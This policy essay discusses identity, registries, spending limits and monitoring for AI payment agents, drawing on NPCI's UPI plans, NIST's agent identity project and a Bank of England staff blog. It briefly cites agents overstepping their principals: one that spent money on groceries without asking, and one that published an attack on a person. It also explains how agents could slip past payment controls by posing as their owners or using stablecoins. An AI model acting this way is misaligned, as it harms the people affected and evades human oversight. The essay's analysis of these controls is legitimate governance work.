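Binding will probably be harder to require once unbound agents are in use. An agent that logs in with Ana's password looks like Ana, so a supplier that later decides to require binding can't find the agents it wants to exclude. Refusing unbound agents also puts more sales at risk as their share of orders grows. Suppose the supplier sells $100,000 of goods a month through agents. A rule against unbound agents puts $5,000 of monthly sales at risk if they place 5% of those orders by value, and $60,000 if they place 60%. At 60%, the supplier probably won't adopt the rule.

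People can start using agents before controls are in place, as has happened in India. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs UPI, the country's instant payment network. Deccan Herald reported that in October 2025 NPCI and its partners announced a pilot in which people could shop and pay through ChatGPT, with the grocery seller Bigbasket among the first merchants. NPCI still has no registry of agents. The pilot doesn't show that agents would stay outside a registry once one opened.

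The need for a common format has the best support. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) lists Google's AP2, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, a Mastercard framework, P3P from the Indian payment company Pine Labs, and two protocols that NPCI is developing. If 20 agent providers each had to arrange trust with 500 merchants, they would need 10,000 agreements. With a shared registry, each company would connect once, for a total of 520 connections.

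Companies that answered a separate NIST request about agent security broadly agreed that agents need their own verifiable credentials. They also saw NIST's digital identity guidelines as an incomplete foundation for agents, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Some, such as Okta, sell identity products and would profit from a standard for such credentials. Merchants could support several credential formats, as card terminals do, if they were willing to pay for it.

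Agreeing early also has a drawback, because a standard may leave out uses that nobody has thought of yet. AP2 added purchases made while the principal is away only in version 0.2, seven months after AP2 was announced. A regulator that had made the first version compulsory would soon have had to revise the rule. *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), by the digital identity software company SpruceID, suggests a partial solution in which each agent has a lasting identity but gets its permissions separately for each task. Regulators could then settle the identity part early and let the permissions keep changing.

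Common rules can also favour companies that are already large. Many apps can use UPI, yet PhonePe and Google Pay control over 80% of its transactions, according to The Next Web (2026). A rule capping each app's share of transactions at 30% is due to take effect on 31 December unless NPCI postpones it again. NPCI's Dilip Asbe says that switching apps is easy and attributes the concentration to newcomers' lack of a workable business model. Whatever the cause, the repeated delays support the argument for acting early, since they show how hard it is to correct a market after people have settled into it.

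Small developers would feel the cost most. If an annual audit cost $50,000, an agent provider with five million customers would pay one cent per customer, while one with a thousand would pay $50 per customer. Regulators can give small firms more time to comply, but some agents would then go longer without being bound to an accountable person. When India's central bank tightened its cybersecurity rules for payment operators in November, large and medium operators had to comply immediately, but small ones got until April 2028 (Kawale, 2026, *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment system operators*).

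These objections are good reasons to standardise very little at first. A verifier needs an agreed way to check who answers for an agent and whether its authority has been revoked. Companies can keep experimenting with the terms of mandates for purchases such as toner or hotel rooms.

### Two unfinished public projects

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, describe a possible project for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). They ask how to bind an agent's identity to a human's when a person must approve its actions, and how to trace an action back to that approval so that nobody can credibly deny it. The project would build a working example from commercial products. It would start with agents inside organisations, where companies have more control, and might later cover public-facing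 and individual agents.

The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the programme for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for superintelligence), still shows the status as "Soliciting Comments" and lists a draft project description among the future steps.

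The NIST post drawn from those comments describes issues that the first project leaves out. Businesses have little or no control over a consumer's agent and may struggle to tell it from a human. The FIDO Alliance's work on credentials that tie agents to their users is at an early stage. The post warns that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure way to connect an agent is also the easy way.

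NPCI came closer to a launch. Its planned Unified Agentic Protocol includes a registry to screen and verify agents, first for UPI and later for cards and bills, according to NDTV Profit's *NPCI Plans Vetting System For AI-Driven UPI Transactions*, but nearly all the details come from unnamed sources. The New Indian Express' *AI agents move closer to UPI payments as India builds authorisation framework* reports that NPCI's chairman, Ajay Kumar Choudhary, has said publicly only that NPCI is examining protocols to identify and authorise agents on UPI.

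Choudhary was speaking on 10 September at the Mumbai conference where NPCI had planned to launch the protocol that day. The payments industry had learned the evening before that the launch was on hold. NPCI needs clearance from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, and Business Standard's sources expected it to spend a few months on user protection and on liability for rogue agents before asking again. NPCI still had not published spending limits in early December, according to Rising Kashmir's *The Autopilot Paradox*. The delay gives NPCI time to fix the design before people rely on it, but Pine Labs has already released P3P, so agent payments in India may begin before NPCI's protocol launches.

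### Payment systems as a point of control

*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, September 2025) proposed using payment systems to control agents generally, not only their shopping. Denton works on payments at the Bank of England and wrote this for its staff blog, which doesn't speak for the Bank. Denton borrows from proposals to regulate AI through advanced chips. Regulators can detect and count chips, deny them to people, and find the few companies that supply them. Payments have the same features, and banks and card networks must already identify customers and block illegal transfers.

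Denton would leave people's payments unchanged and create a second, restricted tier for agents. Agents' wallets would have to be registered and could be capped or limited to certain purposes. Payment companies would flag unusual activity, and in high-risk situations someone would have the power to cut agents off. Denton calls this reversible, because governments could relax the rules if the fears proved exaggerated.

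The restricted tier limits only the agents that use it. An agent that pays with Ana's saved card and password would be in the human tier, with no cap. Denton recognises that agents could also use cryptocurrency, but expects control to remain possible where people exchange it for ordinary money. An agent that earns and spends stablecoins might rarely need to make that exchange.

AI systems can probably act at a meaningful scale without access to money, though Denton argues that they can't. The false police tip and MJ Rathbun's article about Scott Shambaugh cost nothing to send, and an agent can do a lot with computing power that its provider has already paid for.

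Payment controls also miss small mistakes and are better suited to limiting large losses. Denton mentions an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, without asking its user. A weekly grocery budget would have allowed that order, and few fraud monitors would flag it.

Reversing the policy may be harder than Denton suggests. A government can raise a cap in a day, but companies will have built products around compulsory registration, and the records will still exist.

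### Should every merchant learn the principal's name?

Naming Ana to every merchant is simple, and it lets a supplier with an unpaid bill pursue her without anyone's help. But her agent may visit 50 shops to buy one cartridge, and all 50 would learn her identity.

Using a different pseudonym for each site prevents this, and SpruceID's software supports it. But separate pseudonyms also make it harder to spot someone splitting purchases between companies, as in the phishing example. A pseudonym achieves little when an agent orders toner, because the seller needs a delivery address. It matters more when an agent asks about a medical test or posts a comment.

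When the agent MJ Rathbun attacked him, Shambaugh needed somebody to stop it, but he didn't need to know the operator's name. An intermediary that knew the operator could have forwarded Shambaugh's complaint, suspended the agent's credential if nobody answered within a day, and disclosed the operator's name only if a court ordered it.

If a complaint were enough to lift a pseudonym, a company could file one to unmask a critic. But a shop owed $280 would give up if it needed a court order. The intermediary could avoid both problems by collecting small debts itself, as card companies do, and disclosing names only when a court orders it. Its list of names would attract hackers, so a bank, which has to identify its customers anyway, would be a better intermediary than a new company. Such pseudonyms should be the default with merchants, except where the law requires a name.

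### Who should keep the registry and the spending count?

One organisation could keep both the list of approved agents and the count of what they spend, but it doesn't have to.

A central registry spares companies from making separate agreements and gives the principal one place to withdraw permission. Kawale (2026), in *India may allow agentic AI-led UPI transactions under new NPCI protocol*, quotes a person familiar with NPCI's plan as saying the central repository would need to be "regulated and trusted". The registry's operator can shut out a competitor by refusing to list its agents. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have created agent registries, according to NDTV Profit, and all three also develop agents. A public or jointly owned body would have less reason to favour one provider, but its mistakes would affect everyone.

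In *When AI starts spending, India needs a new grammar of consent*, Sakhuja points out that a registry can show which agent acted without showing who is responsible, so each entry also needs a link to the principal or an intermediary.

Whoever sees every payment should keep the running total. Panda (2026), in *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments*, reports that a November draft from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) would require banks to let customers set one daily limit across all digital payment channels. The draft isn't about agents, but if Ana's four agents, each from a different provider, all paid from one account, her bank could use such a limit to cap their combined daily spending.

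A daily limit doesn't fit Ana's budget of $1,000 a month. A limit of $300 a day would allow $9,000 in 30 days, and a limit low enough to keep her within budget, about $33 a day, would block every $280 cartridge. She needs a monthly limit, set at a bank that handles all her agents' payments.

The draft also includes a "stop switch" that would block outgoing payments other than recurring mandates and standing instructions. That exception is sensible for rent, but if banks treated an agent's mandate as a standing instruction, the agent could keep buying after Ana pressed the switch. Banks should decide how to classify agents' mandates before customers rely on the switch in an emergency.

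### What happens when a check is unavailable?

If the registry or the spending count stops responding, a verifier can refuse agents' orders or accept them unchecked. Refusing is safer for each order but can stop a lot of trade. UPI handled over 24.5 billion transactions in August, according to Sakhuja, or about 33 million an hour. If agents made 1% of them, refusing orders during an hour's outage would block about 330,000 transactions. Accepting orders unchecked would give thieves a reason to cause outages.

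Some checks still work without a connection. SpruceID recommends credentials that a verifier can check offline, so the supplier could still confirm the signature and expiry date, and look for a revocation in its latest saved list. But the supplier couldn't confirm how much of Ana's budget was left. If each supplier accepted one order of up to $50 during an outage, an agent that visited ten suppliers could overspend by up to $500. The maximum overspend is the limit per supplier multiplied by the number of suppliers, so the limit has to be small.

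The right choice depends on what a delay would cost and whether someone can undo the action:

| Ana's agent wants to | If the budget check is down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a $40 box of paper from a regular supplier | Accept, within a small allowance | The supplier can take the paper back |
| Send $800 to a new payee by instant transfer | Refuse | The money would be hard to recover |
| Pay a tax bill ten minutes before the deadline | Ask Ana to pay it herself | Both a delay and a wrong payment could be expensive |

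The tax bill is the hardest of these. Denton's separate tiers would help, because Ana could still pay the bill herself if the agents' tier failed, but she would miss the deadline if she were asleep. An agent provider can reduce that risk by having agents pay such bills a few days early. With a fallback like that, refusal is the better default, and the mandate should list the exceptions before the outage so that nobody has to invent them during it.

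### Agents without a provider

People can also run agents on their own computers. Verifiers have good reason to be wary of these agents, because the owner can remove any safeguard and nobody else keeps a log, updates the software or has a way to switch the agent off.

Banning these agents would still be a mistake. Running an agent at home keeps private instructions off a company's servers and gives people an alternative to the large providers. A ban would also push people to let their agents log in as the owner, which is already common. NIST expects people to keep using local agents and recommends running them in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what the agent can reach. A sandbox protects an honest owner from the agent, but a merchant can't tell whether the agent is running in one.

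India's plan may allow self-run agents. Kawale reports that agents on UPI could come from ChatGPT, merchants' apps, or platforms such as OpenClaw, open-source software that people can run themselves. It is unclear who would vouch for self-run agents.

Suppose Ana runs her supplies agent on the studio's computer with a freely downloadable model. Her bank could vouch for her rather than for the software. It would tie a credential to the agent's key and issue a payment token with a limit of perhaps $50 an order and $200 a month. If something went wrong, the bank would cancel the token, which would stop the payments but not the agent. The supplier would know that somebody was accountable for the orders. Low limits would make up for the lack of a provider, and the bank could raise them after some months without trouble.

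This leaves out actions that don't need money. astral100 (2026) asks NIST, in a comment titled *Re*, to include decentralised identifiers for agents on open networks. Owners can replace these identifiers at will, so a site that publishes agents' posts would still have to require an account with a reachable owner or limit what newcomers can do.

### How much may monitors read?

A monitor often needs to see the principal's instruction to recognize an unwanted purchase, and instructions can be very private. Suppose Ana writes: "Book a room near the fertility clinic for 3 to 5 March, under $400, and keep it off the studio's card because I haven't told my business partner." The hotel needs the dates, and the bank needs the amount and the permitted account. Neither needs the rest. But a monitor that hasn't seen the whole instruction might not notice if the agent sent the confirmation to the studio's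 shared inbox.

Current projects differ widely on what to record. Booth and colleagues propose recording where user prompts and other data came from, to help decide what an agent may do. Sakhuja wants a record of what the user asked, how the agent understood it and why it paid, because a bare entry such as "₹1,850 paid to a merchant" can't settle a dispute over whether the agent should have chosen that merchant. Asbe also wants systems that can trace a user's instructions and consent when something goes wrong. But Kawale's sources say that under NPCI's planned protocol, NPCI would keep logs to verify that agents were trustworthy but wouldn't see what the agents bought.

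These aims are compatible if different parties hold different records. The agent provider already has Ana's words, so a monitor can run there and send the bank only a result, such as "the payment matches the approved dates and price". The provider can put a hash of the instruction in the mandate, with random data added as in AP2. If Ana later disputes the booking, she can give the text to whoever is judging the case, and they can check it against the hash.

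The provider would still be checking its own agent, and it might overlook mistakes that would cost it money. Outside auditors could test its monitor on invented instructions, without reading anyone's real ones. SpruceID warns that logs can leak sensitive data, so the provider should delete the text once the time for disputes has passed. Ana could not then prove an older mistake unless she had kept her own copy, but many people would accept that for an instruction like this one.
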